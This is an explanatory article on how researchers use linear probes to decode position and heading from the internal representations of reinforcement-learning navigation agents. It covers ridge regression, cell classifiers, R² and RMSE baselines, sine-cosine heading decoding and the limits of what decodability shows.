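# Linear decoding of position and heading from the representations of navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning

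## Navigation agents, their internal representations and linear probes

A navigation agent is a computer program that steers a simulated or robotic body from one place to another. Many navigation agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a reward when it reaches a goal, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that rewards come more often. Linear decoding is a way to examine what information such a network contains. Researchers record the network's internal activity as the agent moves, then fit a linear model that predicts the agent's position, or the direction it faces, from that activity.

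In an early study, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to find goals in computer-generated 3D mazes. One agent received a small colour image at every step, along with its velocity, previous action and previous reward. It was also trained to predict the distance to the surfaces in front of it. Its coordinates were neither an input nor a prediction target. The researchers divided the floor of a small maze into 50 cells and trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's cell from the activations in its memory. The classifier was right 85.5% of the time. Early in an episode, it spread probability over many cells. The probability became concentrated on the correct cell as the agent moved around, then spread out again whenever the agent reached the goal and the game moved it to a new location.

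The result is compatible with the agent having learned where it was and used that knowledge to steer, but also with some less interesting explanations.

### Policy, value and the missing state

At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is just a number (in these mazes, ten points for the goal and one for an apple). The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each available action. Its value function is a forecast of how much reward will follow if the agent keeps to that policy. With s for the state of the world and γ for a discount factor slightly below 1,

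V(s) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | s_t = s ]

Many navigation networks compute both a policy and a forecast of future reward, and training makes the policy favour actions that turn out better than the forecast. This objective does not include position. If the network represents position anyway, either doing so helped the agent earn reward or the information was contained in something else the network represents, such as the image.

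An agent with a camera seldom observes the full state s, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Two corridors with the same wallpaper produce the same picture but may require different turns. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an ideal solution, in which the agent keeps a belief state, a probability for every possible state of the world given all its past observations and actions, and updates it by Bayes' rule at each step. The belief state contains everything an optimal policy needs from the past, but computing it exactly is infeasible in most realistic settings.

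Neural networks make do with a learned memory. A typical agent has an image encoder, usually a convolutional network, which turns the current picture o_t into a vector e_t. A recurrent network then combines e_t with the vector that it produced one step earlier:

e_t = E(o_t)

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, e_t)

Here h_t is the recurrent state. F is usually an LSTM or a GRU, both of which use gates to control how much of the old memory is kept at each update. A representation is the vector of activations at any chosen layer at one time step, so e_t and h_t are both representations.

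If the same picture occurs twice, the encoder output e_t is the same both times, wherever the agent has been in between. Position can therefore be decoded from e_t only to the extent that the current view reveals it. The recurrent state can differ between two identical views, because it may carry traces of earlier views or a running sum of the agent's movements. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes the extreme case, agents with no camera that sensed only their own motion and still succeeded in about 95% of attempts in new environments. Such agents can get information beyond their latest movement only from memory.

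### Position, heading and two frames of reference

On a flat floor, position is a pair of coordinates, (x, y), and heading is the angle θ between the direction the agent faces and some fixed direction such as east. Because an angle wraps round at 360 degrees, researchers usually decode its sine and cosine instead of the raw number. Position and heading are both allocentric, which means they are measured in a fixed frame set by the environment or by the agent's starting point. Egocentric quantities are measured relative to the agent's body. For example, "the kitchen is in the north-west corner" is allocentric and stays true as the agent walks around, while "the kitchen is ahead on the left" is egocentric and may be false after a single turn.

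Camera images and movement commands are egocentric, while a remembered goal location is often allocentric, so something has to translate. If the goal lies at (g_x, g_y), its bearing relative to the agent's nose is

β = atan2(g_y − y, g_x − x) − θ

where atan2 returns the angle of a vector from its two components. Take a goal four metres due north of the agent. An agent that faces north should walk straight on, and an agent on the same spot that faces east should first turn left by 90 degrees. Position alone does not settle the action, and neither does heading. Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber (2020), in *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same translation in animals, where it would let a subject select "turn left" at one particular intersection.

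Position and heading also suffice to predict their own future. If the agent turns by ω_t and moves by v_t, measured in its own body frame, then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ω_t

(x, y)_{t+1} = (x, y)_t + R(θ_t) v_t

where R(θ) is the matrix that rotates a vector by θ. Adding up movements in this way is path integration, or dead reckoning. It needs heading at every step, since a metre "forward" means nothing on a map until one knows which way forward is. In a maze with a fixed layout and a known goal, then, position and heading determine the view, the way to the goal and (together with the next movement) the next position and heading. That makes them the natural candidates for the hidden state. If the layout or the goal changes from one episode to the next, the hidden state has to include those as well.

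*A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the ways in which animals and robots get to a goal, and several of them need no coordinates. An agent can head for a visible landmark, climb an odour gradient, or follow a wall that happens to lead to the right place. Good navigation is therefore weak evidence of an internal position estimate, which is one reason researchers look inside the network.

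### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that predicts a known variable from frozen representations. To predict coordinates from the representation z_t at step t, the probe computes W z_t + b, with weights W and offsets b chosen to make the squared error small. To predict a maze cell, it converts the same kind of weighted sums into probabilities with a softmax function.

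The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe should measure the agent without changing it, so the agent's weights stay fixed and no gradient, the signal by which a neural network learns, passes from the probe back into the agent. Mirowski and colleagues likewise let their position decoder use the agent's representation but not change it. The correct answers come from the simulator, which has to track the agent's exact coordinates to draw the next image. Both kinds of linear probe are easy to fit because the problem is convex and so has no misleading local optima.

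Linear decodability is the accuracy of a linear probe on data not used to fit it. Separate data are needed because even a linear probe can fit chance patterns in a small sample. For example, a classifier from 256 activations to 50 cells has 12,850 parameters. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the original model and its training data.

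One reason to restrict the probe to a linear model, even though a deeper one would often be more accurate, is that a linear model adds little computation of its own. A large network with enough labelled examples can learn to compute location from raw camera images. If it did equally well on an agent's activations, the result would not show whether the agent or the decoder had computed the location.

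The other part is that agents often compute their output linearly from their last hidden layer. In Mirowski and colleagues' agents, the policy and the value are each a separate linear layer on top of that layer. At each step, the policy can therefore use only weighted sums of the hidden layer's activations, as a linear probe does. *SEMNAV* (2025), a visual navigation system that learns by imitation, instead has a small nonlinear network between the recurrent state and the action scores, so its policy could use information that a linear probe would miss.

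Even where the match holds, it does not establish that the agent uses position to choose its current action. The maze agents had eight actions and one value estimate, so the output layers formed nine weighted sums of the memory vector's 256 numbers. The combination of activations that carries position could be orthogonal to all nine sets of weights. It would then have no effect on the current action, though it might affect later ones, because the recurrent state also feeds the next memory update. On the broader question of linearity, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites critics who consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others who consider them needlessly restrictive.

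### Place cells, head-direction cells and population decoding

Neuroscientists decoded location from brain activity long before anyone decoded it from maze agents. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus, neurons that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular region of its enclosure. Head-direction cells, which Taube and colleagues described in 1990, fire when the animal faces a particular allocentric direction. As Parra-Barrero and colleagues recount, visual cues anchor these preferred directions, so when experimenters rotate the cues, the preferred directions of all the cells rotate with them. The cells also respond to self-motion, which suggests a role in path integration.

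Recordings in larger spaces show that one place cell can have several firing regions, so a single cell's activity is ambiguous and identifying a location takes the combined activity of many cells. In *Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2019) recorded 63 hippocampal neurons from a rat in an arena one metre square and predicted the rat's location with a median error of about 10 centimetres. Their decoder was a recurrent network that took in 100 successive windows of activity. A simple Bayesian decoder limited to one window had a median error of 12 centimetres. Decoding accuracy is a lower bound on the information in the cells, and part of the recurrent network's advantage came from combining evidence over time.

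Linear decoders are less powerful than nonlinear ones, but their results are easier to interpret. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) explains that if a variable is linearly decodable, a single downstream neuron with enough connections could extract it. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". The paper also warns that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". This problem remains in artificial agents, but it is easier to address because a researcher can record every unit without noise, compare the network with an untrained copy, and overwrite its memory mid-episode.

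### Four claims that a successful probe may seem to support

A sentence such as "the agent represents its position" can mean any of the following:

1. The information is present: the representation depends statistically on position.
2. The information is linearly available: a linear probe recovers position on new data.
3. The information was learned: training put it there, or at least made it easier to recover.
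4. The information is used: the agent would behave differently if that part of the representation were different.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws up a similar list from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. It distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the agent's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For navigation agents, the main concern is usually the effect of training rather than whether position is useful.

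The claim that a representation contains information about position is weak, since even the camera image contains it in a maze where every spot looks different. Containing this information also doesn't guarantee that some decoder can predict position well. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a short proof that carries over to an agent in a corridor. Suppose an activation equals the square of the agent's displacement from the midpoint. The activation determines how far the agent is from the midpoint but not which side it is on. If both sides are equally likely at every distance, no function of the activation predicts the signed displacement with a smaller average squared error than always guessing the midpoint.

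Information can become easier to decode linearly even as the total amount of it shrinks. Each layer of a feedforward network can only preserve or lose the information about the image that the previous layer contained. Yet when Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear model could use. A representation can also contain information that a linear probe decodes poorly. In experiments on a language model that navigates grids, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe reconstructed the contents of an 11-by-11 grid with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence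 that the information is missing, though part of that gap may come from computation that the nonlinear probe itself performs.

Successful decoding does not show that the information was learned, because random networks can be surprisingly good feature extractors. Alain and Bengio also probed a small, untrained digit-recognition network, and its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. An agent's untrained encoder may similarly preserve much of the information about location in the image. Where training does make the difference, one still has to identify which part of it is responsible. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, decoded allocentric position from the recurrent state of a foraging agent that had an extra training objective, to predict its own position. Without that objective, decoding fell to chance, so reward by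 itself had apparently not produced a position code that their probe could find.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish, because a probe only reads the representation and does not test its effect on the agent's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing information is used requires evidence beyond showing it is represented, usually from removing or changing the information and checking what happens downstream. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that decodability and causal effect can differ in an image network that counts objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from certain activations, but swapping those activations between images did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about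 the count. The equivalent experiment on a maze agent is to alter the part of its memory from which the probe decodes position and check whether the agent turns as if it were somewhere else.

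## Recovering position with a linear model

To collect data for a position probe, a researcher runs the frozen agent through many episodes and records its representation z_t and true position p_t = (x_t, y_t) at every time step. The agent's behaviour during these episodes determines which places the data cover. The recurrent agent in *ALER* (2026), for example, acted greedily during recording, always taking the action it rated highest.

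Researchers fit the probe on some of the rows and test it on the rest. Neighbouring steps are so similar that randomly splitting individual steps would put near-copies of the fitting data in the test set, so researchers keep longer stretches together. *ALER* fitted its probes on 75% of the episodes and tested them on the rest. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which studies an agent that steers an unmanned aircraft, used episodes from 250 random seeds for fitting and episodes from 250 other seeds for testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead split each episode, fitting on the first 75% of its steps and testing on the last 25%.

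Before fitting, most researchers standardise each unit by subtracting its mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the fitting data alone. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) probed a transformer that navigates small gridworlds, using 90% of 600 gridworlds for fitting. Their linear model had one setting, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and they tried ten values between 1 and 10,000. For each value, they fitted the probe on four fifths of the fitting data and checked it on the other fifth, repeating this until they had checked it on every fifth. They then refitted the probe on all the fitting data, using the value with the best average score, and tested it on the gridworlds they had set aside.

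The way a probe is evaluated can change its score. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, trained several versions of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and probed them for the position of a moving point. R-squared scores in the training logs ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974. When Singh scored the same encoders again with a single protocol on identical frames, the scores differed by only 0.0006.

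### Ridge regression to coordinates

The usual model for coordinates is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970. It chooses the weights W and offsets b that minimise

Σ_t ‖p_t − W z_t − b‖² + λ ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared distance between true and predicted positions. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty strength λ that the researcher sets. The offsets carry no penalty, because there is no reason to pull predictions towards the corner of the room where the coordinates happen to be zero. Let Z be the matrix of representations, with one row per step and the mean of each column subtracted, and let P be the matrix of positions treated the same way. The solution is then

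Wᵀ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀP,  b = p̄ − W z̄

where p̄ and z̄ are the means over the fitting data and I is the identity matrix.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which fails when there are many units and few samples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded two coordinates from 512 units, so their probe had 1,026 parameters. If a researcher fitted such a probe to only 300 recorded steps, then unless some of the representations were redundant, infinitely many choices of weights would reproduce all 300 positions exactly, even if the positions had been shuffled. The formula would also fail, because ZᵀZ would have no inverse. More data do not always make ZᵀZ invertible. Some recurrent units in the foraging agents stayed inactive for entire episodes, which is why the researchers used ridge.

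Adding λI makes the matrix invertible even when ZᵀZ is singular, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, so there is always exactly one solution. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows what kind of solution it is. The activations vary a lot along some directions (their leading principal components) and hardly at all along others. If s_j² is the sum of squares of the activations along direction j, ridge multiplies that direction's contribution to the fit by

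s_j² / (s_j² + λ)

With λ = 10, a direction with s_j² = 1,000 keeps 99% of its contribution and one with s_j² = 1 keeps 9%. This biases the predictions towards the mean position but makes them depend much less on chance variation in a small sample. In the case with 300 steps, as λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data perfectly.

Ridge regression favours a position signal that accounts for much of the variation in activity. A weak signal needs large weights, which the penalty discourages even if the signal is perfectly reliable. Standardising the units helps if the signal is in a few low-variance units, but helps less if it is a small fluctuation shared across many high-variance units.

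### A classifier over locations

The alternative is a linear classifier over K cells of the floor. Each cell k has its own weights w_k and offset b_k, and the weighted sums, called logits, go through the softmax function:

q_k = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

Fitting makes the probability of the true cell as high as possible, on average, in logarithms. Besides their 50-cell mazes, Mirowski and colleagues used larger ones with 135 cells and one, shaped like the letter I, with 77. The output at each step is a probability map of the maze, and one number summarises how spread out it is, the entropy

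H = −Σ_k q_k log₂ q_k

For 50 cells, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one cell has all the probability, to 5.64 bits, when all cells are equally likely.

A classifier that outputs a probability for each location on a map can represent ambiguity about the agent's position, unlike a regression that outputs one pair of coordinates. For example, opposite arms of the I-shaped maze look nearly identical. If the agent's memory is compatible with two arms, the classifier can give each of them half the probability, while the regression minimises its squared error by predicting a point between them, where the agent is not. With the same limitation of squared error in mind, Mirowski and colleagues also tried classification for their agent's depth prediction.

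Classifying position into grid cells takes a larger linear probe than regressing coordinates and gives a coarser answer. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) divided part of London into 50 by 50 cells, each 100 metres square. Its decoder was a small nonlinear network, but a linear classifier from the same 256 memory units would have needed 642,500 parameters, against 514 for a linear regression to two coordinates. Even when the predicted cell is correct, the agent can be 70 metres from the cell's centre. A linear classifier also benefits from a penalty on its weights because, as Hastie points out, the best-fitting weights without a penalty are infinite if the classes are perfectly separable.

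### Scores and their baselines

For predicted coordinates, the root-mean-square error is

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ_t ‖p_t − p̂_t‖² )

where p̂_t is the predicted position and n the number of test steps. It comes out in metres, or in cells if the coordinates count cells. Some researchers compute it separately for x and y, which gives a smaller number for the same predictions (by a factor of √2 if the two errors are equal).

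The trivial baseline ignores the representation and always predicts the mean position in the fitting data, like the "dummy regressor" in Inria's *Comparing model performance with a simple baseline*. In a square room of side L that the agent visits evenly, this baseline has an RMSE of L/√6, or about 4.1 metres if the room is 10 metres wide. An RMSE of two metres, which would be poor in a small room, would therefore be excellent in a city.

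R-squared builds the comparison into the score:

R² = 1 − Σ_t ‖p_t − p̂_t‖² / Σ_t ‖p_t − p̄‖²

Here p̄ is the mean over the test data. In `r2_score`, scikit-learn's widely used Python implementation, perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the mean scores 0. Predictions worse than the mean score below 0, with no lower limit. The unmanned-aircraft study standardised each target and scored its probes with 1 − RMSE², which equals R² if the target has a variance of 1 on the test data.

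A probe with a high R² can still have a large position error. The remaining error is √(1 − R²) times the baseline error, so an R² of 0.90 leaves 32% of the baseline error. In the 10-metre room that is 1.3 metres, enough to put the decoded position on the wrong side of a wall. An R² of 0.99 leaves 0.4 metres.

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of test steps on which the most probable cell is the true one. The trivial baseline always predicts the most common cell in the fitting data. Its accuracy is 2% if the agent visits 50 cells equally, but 30% if the agent spends 30% of its time in the cell next to the goal. Fang and Rajan report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which lowers this baseline to 1/K.

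A small example shows how the scores relate. The corridor is four metres long, and the network has a single unit. In the five steps used for fitting, the unit's activation z is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 when the agent is at 0.5, 1.1, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.6 metres. The mean position is 2.0 metres, and with λ = 0 the weight is 8/10 = 0.8, so the probe predicts 2.0 + 0.8z. The probe is then tested on four steps, with the corridor divided into four one-metre cells. The probe's cell is the one that contains its prediction.

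| Activation | True position | Predicted position | True cell | Predicted cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.6 m | 1.2 m | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 m | 2.2 m | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.9 m | 3.6 m | 4 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 0.38, so the RMSE is 0.31 metres and R² is 0.93. Always predicting 2.0 metres would give an RMSE of 1.20 metres. The accuracy is 75%, against 50% for always naming cell 2, the most common cell in the fitting data. Accuracy ignores distance, so the 40-centimetre error in the second row counts as correct while the 30-centimetre error in the third counts as wrong. With λ = 10, the weight would halve to 0.4, the predictions would move towards the middle of the corridor, and R² would fall to 0.72. With one unit and five clean samples, there is little overfitting for a penalty to prevent.

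An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. In the rat recordings of Tampuu and colleagues, the simple Bayesian decoder's mean error was 15.8 centimetres, well above its median of 12, because a few of its guesses were off by more than half a metre. RMSE is even more sensitive to such guesses because it squares the errors. The researchers' recurrent decoder was also more accurate in the parts of the arena that the rat visited often, where it had more training examples. A single score therefore mostly reflects the probe's accuracy in the places the agent visits most.

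### What a good score leaves open

Suppose a network has one unit per maze cell, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Such a code contains no geometry. Any two cells differ in exactly two units, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the maze. A linear regression reads it perfectly all the same. Let the weights of unit k be the coordinates of that cell's centre, c_k. When the agent is in cell j,

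W z = Σ_k c_k z_k = c_j

The only remaining error is the agent's distance from the centre of its cell, which gives an R² of 0.984 in a maze of 5 by 10 cells visited evenly. The probe's weights contain the layout of the maze because they were fitted to the simulator's coordinates. A linear probe on the same network could predict any other number assigned to the cells, including one drawn at random for each cell.

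Now suppose the network has just two units, and their activations are the coordinates p themselves. A linear classifier can name the cell exactly. The squared distance from the agent to a cell centre is

‖p − c_k‖² = ‖p‖² − 2 c_k·p + ‖c_k‖²

The term ‖p‖² is the same for every cell, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of

c_k·p − ‖c_k‖²/2

This is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, so it can serve as a logit in a linear classifier. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) uses the same identity to show that choosing the nearer of two class averages is a linear classifier. For square cells of equal size, the nearest centre is always that of the cell the agent is in.

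Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 leaves the chosen cell unchanged but concentrates more of the probability on it. In the four-metre corridor, an agent at 1.9 metres gets logits of 0.825, 1.725, 1.625 and 0.525. The softmax gives the second cell, which has the largest logit, a probability of 38%, and the entropy of the map is 1.84 bits. With logits 20 times larger, the probability is 88% and the entropy is 0.53 bits, although the network's activations are identical. Since the penalty limits how large the probe's weights grow, the entropy partly reflects the researcher's choice of λ. Changes in entropy during an episode, with the probe held fixed, are therefore better evidence about the agent than the absolute entropy.

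Many codes lie between a list of separate places and a pair of coordinates. In *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018), each position has its own vector spread over many units, and multiplying any such vector by one matrix gives a heat map over positions. The model never represents the coordinates explicitly. A good score from either kind of probe could therefore come from either extreme or from something in between.

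Leaving whole regions out of the fit can distinguish a network with one unit per cell from one that encodes coordinates. Suppose the fitting data for the 5-by-10 maze omit the last two columns of cells. In the one-unit-per-cell network, the units for those cells were silent throughout the fitting data, so ridge regression gives them zero weight. When the agent enters the missing columns, the probe predicts roughly the mean of the positions it was fitted on, about five cells away. With the coordinate code, the probe extrapolates linearly and predicts the correct position. The test requires regression because a classifier cannot learn to predict a cell for which it has no examples.

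Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran this kind of test on language models. They first fitted ridge probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. These probes might succeed even if the model recorded only which country a place is in, because the probe could have learned where each country is. To test this, they refitted the probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For their largest model, the figure rose from 0.071 with the country included to 0.164 without it. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call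 this weak evidence that the model itself had learned spatial features, since features for regions larger than a country could produce a similar result.

In a maze, too, units that respond over broad, overlapping areas would let a probe fill in a single missing cell from its neighbours, so the gap in the training positions should be at least a room or a corridor wide. Failure is also ambiguous, because a coordinate code that bends or saturates near the walls would extrapolate badly. In the T-shaped mazes of *ALER*, a probe for an earlier cue scored 0.52 when applied unchanged to a corridor of a different length and 0.98 when refitted there, so the information was present in a different form.

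### The choice of origin

A linear probe can recover position equally well whether coordinates start from the corner of a room or its centre, and whether the axes point north or north-east. Its weights and offsets can compensate for any such change that is the same in every episode. The choice of origin affects decoding when the origin moves between episodes.

Path integration from the start of each episode gives an agent its displacement, d_t = p_t − p_0, where p_0 is the starting position. If p_0 varies, the same displacement corresponds to different places in the room, and no fixed offset can correct for that. Along one axis, if the starting position is independent of the displacement, the best linear probe for room coordinates reaches

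R² = Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(p_0))

When starting positions have a standard deviation of 3 metres and displacements have a standard deviation of 1 metre, a probe that predicts room coordinates from a perfect code for displacement has an R² of only 0.10. A probe that predicts displacement from a perfect code for room coordinates has the same R², because in both cases R² is the squared correlation between the two quantities. Random starting headings lower R² further for an agent without a compass. It can measure displacement only relative to the direction it first faced, so its axes rotate from one episode to the next.

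Whether an experiment can distinguish position in the arena from position relative to the start depends on how its episodes begin. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged both, but every episode began at the centre of the arena, so the two differed by a constant and a probe would score the same on either. Mirowski and colleagues randomized the starting place and heading in their mazes, so displacement alone could not explain their classifier's success at identifying maze cells.

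If starting points vary, a researcher can compute start-relative coordinates from the logged starting position and heading, then fit one probe for those coordinates and another for maze coordinates. An agent placed in a familiar maze might rely on its own movements until it recognises a landmark, and then on the maze's layout. Plotting both probes' scores against time since the start would reveal this switch, which an average over the episode would obscure.

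## Recovering heading with sine and cosine

A linear probe can predict coordinates directly, but heading is an angle and needs an extra step. An agent that turns from 359 degrees to 1 degree has turned only 2 degrees, but the number falls by 358. The agent's activations usually change very little during such a turn, and so does any weighted sum of them. Fang and Rajan faced this problem when they decoded the direction from their transformer's current position to the goal. They predicted the sine and cosine of the angle with two ridge regressions, then converted the predictions back into an angle. Applied to the second of the model's three layers, this method accurately recovered the goal direction in gridworlds they had not used to fit the regressions.

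### Why the angle itself is a poor target

Suppose a network has two units, whose activations are exactly cos θ and sin θ, and the agent faces every direction equally often. The two units determine heading completely. A linear probe for θ computes

θ̂ = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

Over a full circle, the sine and cosine each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2, and they are uncorrelated, so least squares sets each coefficient separately. The offset a is the mean heading, π. The other two coefficients are

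b = E[θ cos θ] / (1/2) = 0

c = E[θ sin θ] / (1/2) = −2

Integration by parts gives these values. From 0 to 2π, the integral of θ cos θ is 0 and the integral of θ sin θ is −2π, and dividing by 2π turns each integral into an average. The best linear fit is therefore

θ̂ = π − 2 sin θ

The predictions have a variance of 4 × 1/2 = 2, while θ has a variance of (2π)²/12 = π²/3, so

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

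| True heading | Predicted heading | Angular error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 45° | 99° | 54° |
| 90° | 65° | 25° |
| 135° | 99° | 36° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° |

The errors between 180 and 360 degrees mirror these. The probe makes the same prediction whether the agent faces east (0 degrees) or west (180 degrees), and it never predicts a heading within 65 degrees of east. Its average error is 48 degrees, even though the two units encode heading perfectly. Measuring heading from north would only move the worst errors to north, because the jump from 360 to 0 degrees always occurs at the direction from which heading is measured.

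R² can be even higher when the agent can face only four directions, as in many gridworlds. With targets of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the best linear fit predicts 45 degrees for the first two and 225 degrees for the others. Its R² is 0.80, but every prediction is off by 45 degrees and the probe cannot distinguish east from north.

### Two regressions and atan2

Sine-cosine decoding fits one linear regression to each component of the heading and combines their predictions:

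ĉ = w_c · z + b_c

ŝ = w_s · z + b_s

θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

In the two-unit network, weights of (1, 0) for the cosine and (0, 1) for the sine, with offsets of zero, reproduce both targets exactly. No other weights give zero squared error, so ordinary least squares finds these. The decoded heading is atan2(sin θ, cos θ), which equals θ for every heading, including 0. Neither target jumps at 0, since between 359 degrees and 1 degree the sine goes from −0.017 to 0.017 and the cosine stays close to 1.

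The function atan2 takes both components because their ratio is ambiguous. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same ratio, so the ordinary arctangent returns 45 degrees for both, although the second vector points to 225 degrees. *A Positioning Method Based on Place Cells and Head-Direction Cells*, which describes a navigation system modelled on the brain, uses the ordinary arctangent and then adds 180 or 360 degrees depending on the signs of the two components. atan2 makes this correction automatically. In most programming languages, its first argument is the sine. If a researcher swaps the arguments, a heading of θ is decoded as 90 degrees minus θ, which reverses the direction of every turn.

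The method has also been useful outside gridworlds. For example, *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024) recovered heading to within a few degrees from features of single camera images.

### Angular error

Angular error is the shorter of the two arcs between the true and the decoded heading. *CREG* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models, computes it as

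e = | ((θ̂ − θ + 180°) mod 360°) − 180° |

For a true heading of 10 degrees and a prediction of 350, the raw difference is 340 degrees and the formula gives 20. The remainder has to be non-negative, as it is in Python. In C, the remainder can be negative, and the formula then fails for some pairs of angles.

This wrapping has to happen at every step, before any averaging. Suppose a probe is off by 10 degrees on two steps, in opposite directions across east, so the raw differences are 350 and −350 degrees. Without wrapping, the differences average to zero and their absolute values average to 350 degrees, but the average angular error is 10 degrees.

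If the true heading is uniformly distributed and the guess is independent of it, the wrapped error is spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so its mean and median are both 90 degrees. Without wrapping, the absolute difference between two random headings averages 120 degrees, so a researcher who forgot to wrap might conclude that a probe performing at chance was worse than chance.

The 90-degree chance level applies when headings are evenly spread. If an agent in a corridor faces east 80% of the time and west 20%, always guessing "east" gives an average error of only 36 degrees. A control fitted to the same data can reflect this uneven spread. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) decoded joint and pole angles from world models of simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They trained control probes on shuffled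 targets, also passed the controls' sine and cosine predictions through atan2, and reported each probe's error as a percentage of the control's. With small nonlinear probes, the errors for positions and angles were mostly between 0% and 7%. If the control's error were 90 degrees, 7% would be about 6 degrees.

### The length of the decoded vector

The two predictions form a vector (ĉ, ŝ), and atan2 uses only its direction. Its length,

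r = √(ĉ² + ŝ²)

is 1 if both predictions are perfect. A penalty on the weights usually makes it shorter. In the two-unit network, with n steps of fitting data, ridge regression multiplies both predictions by (n/2) / (n/2 + λ). With 1,000 steps and λ = 500, the vector has half its proper length but still points in exactly the right direction.

Unequal shrinkage does bias the angle. Suppose the unit that carries the cosine also responds to something unrelated to heading, such as distance from a wall, and that this unrelated variation has the same variance as the cosine. Least squares then halves the unit's weight, and the predicted cosine is on average half its true value. If the sine stays intact, a heading of 45 degrees turns into

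atan2(0.707, 0.354) = 63.4°

Headings of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees do not change, while those in between shift towards the north-south axis by up to 19.5 degrees. A plot of the signed error against the true heading would show this pattern, which an average of absolute errors hides.

Even equal shrinkage can cause bias if the agent faces some directions more often than others, because ridge regression shrinks predictions towards the mean of the fitting data. Suppose the agent faces east more often than west, so that its average cosine is 0.4 and its average sine is 0. If the probe halves every deviation from these averages, it predicts the vector (0.2, 0.5) for an agent facing north. That vector points to 68 degrees instead of 90.

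A short vector can also mean that the activity leaves the heading uncertain. Squared error is smallest when ĉ and ŝ are the average cosine and sine over all the headings that occur with the same activity, although a linear probe reaches those averages only if they are linear in the activations. If an activation pattern is equally compatible with every heading within 30 degrees of the true one, the average vector has a length of 0.95. Widening the range to within 90 degrees reduces the length to 0.64. With a fixed probe, a vector that lengthens during an episode would therefore suggest that the agent's memory was encoding heading more precisely. The vector's absolute length is less informative, as is the absolute entropy of a position classifier.

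Some systems deliberately discard the vector's length. *RingNav* (2026) describes a visual heading estimator whose only memory is the pair (cos θ, sin θ), stored in 8 bytes. At each step, it rotates the pair by the turn estimated from the images and rescales the result to length 1 to remove rounding errors. A linear probe would read the estimated heading from this memory perfectly, but the vector's length would not show whether estimation errors had accumulated.

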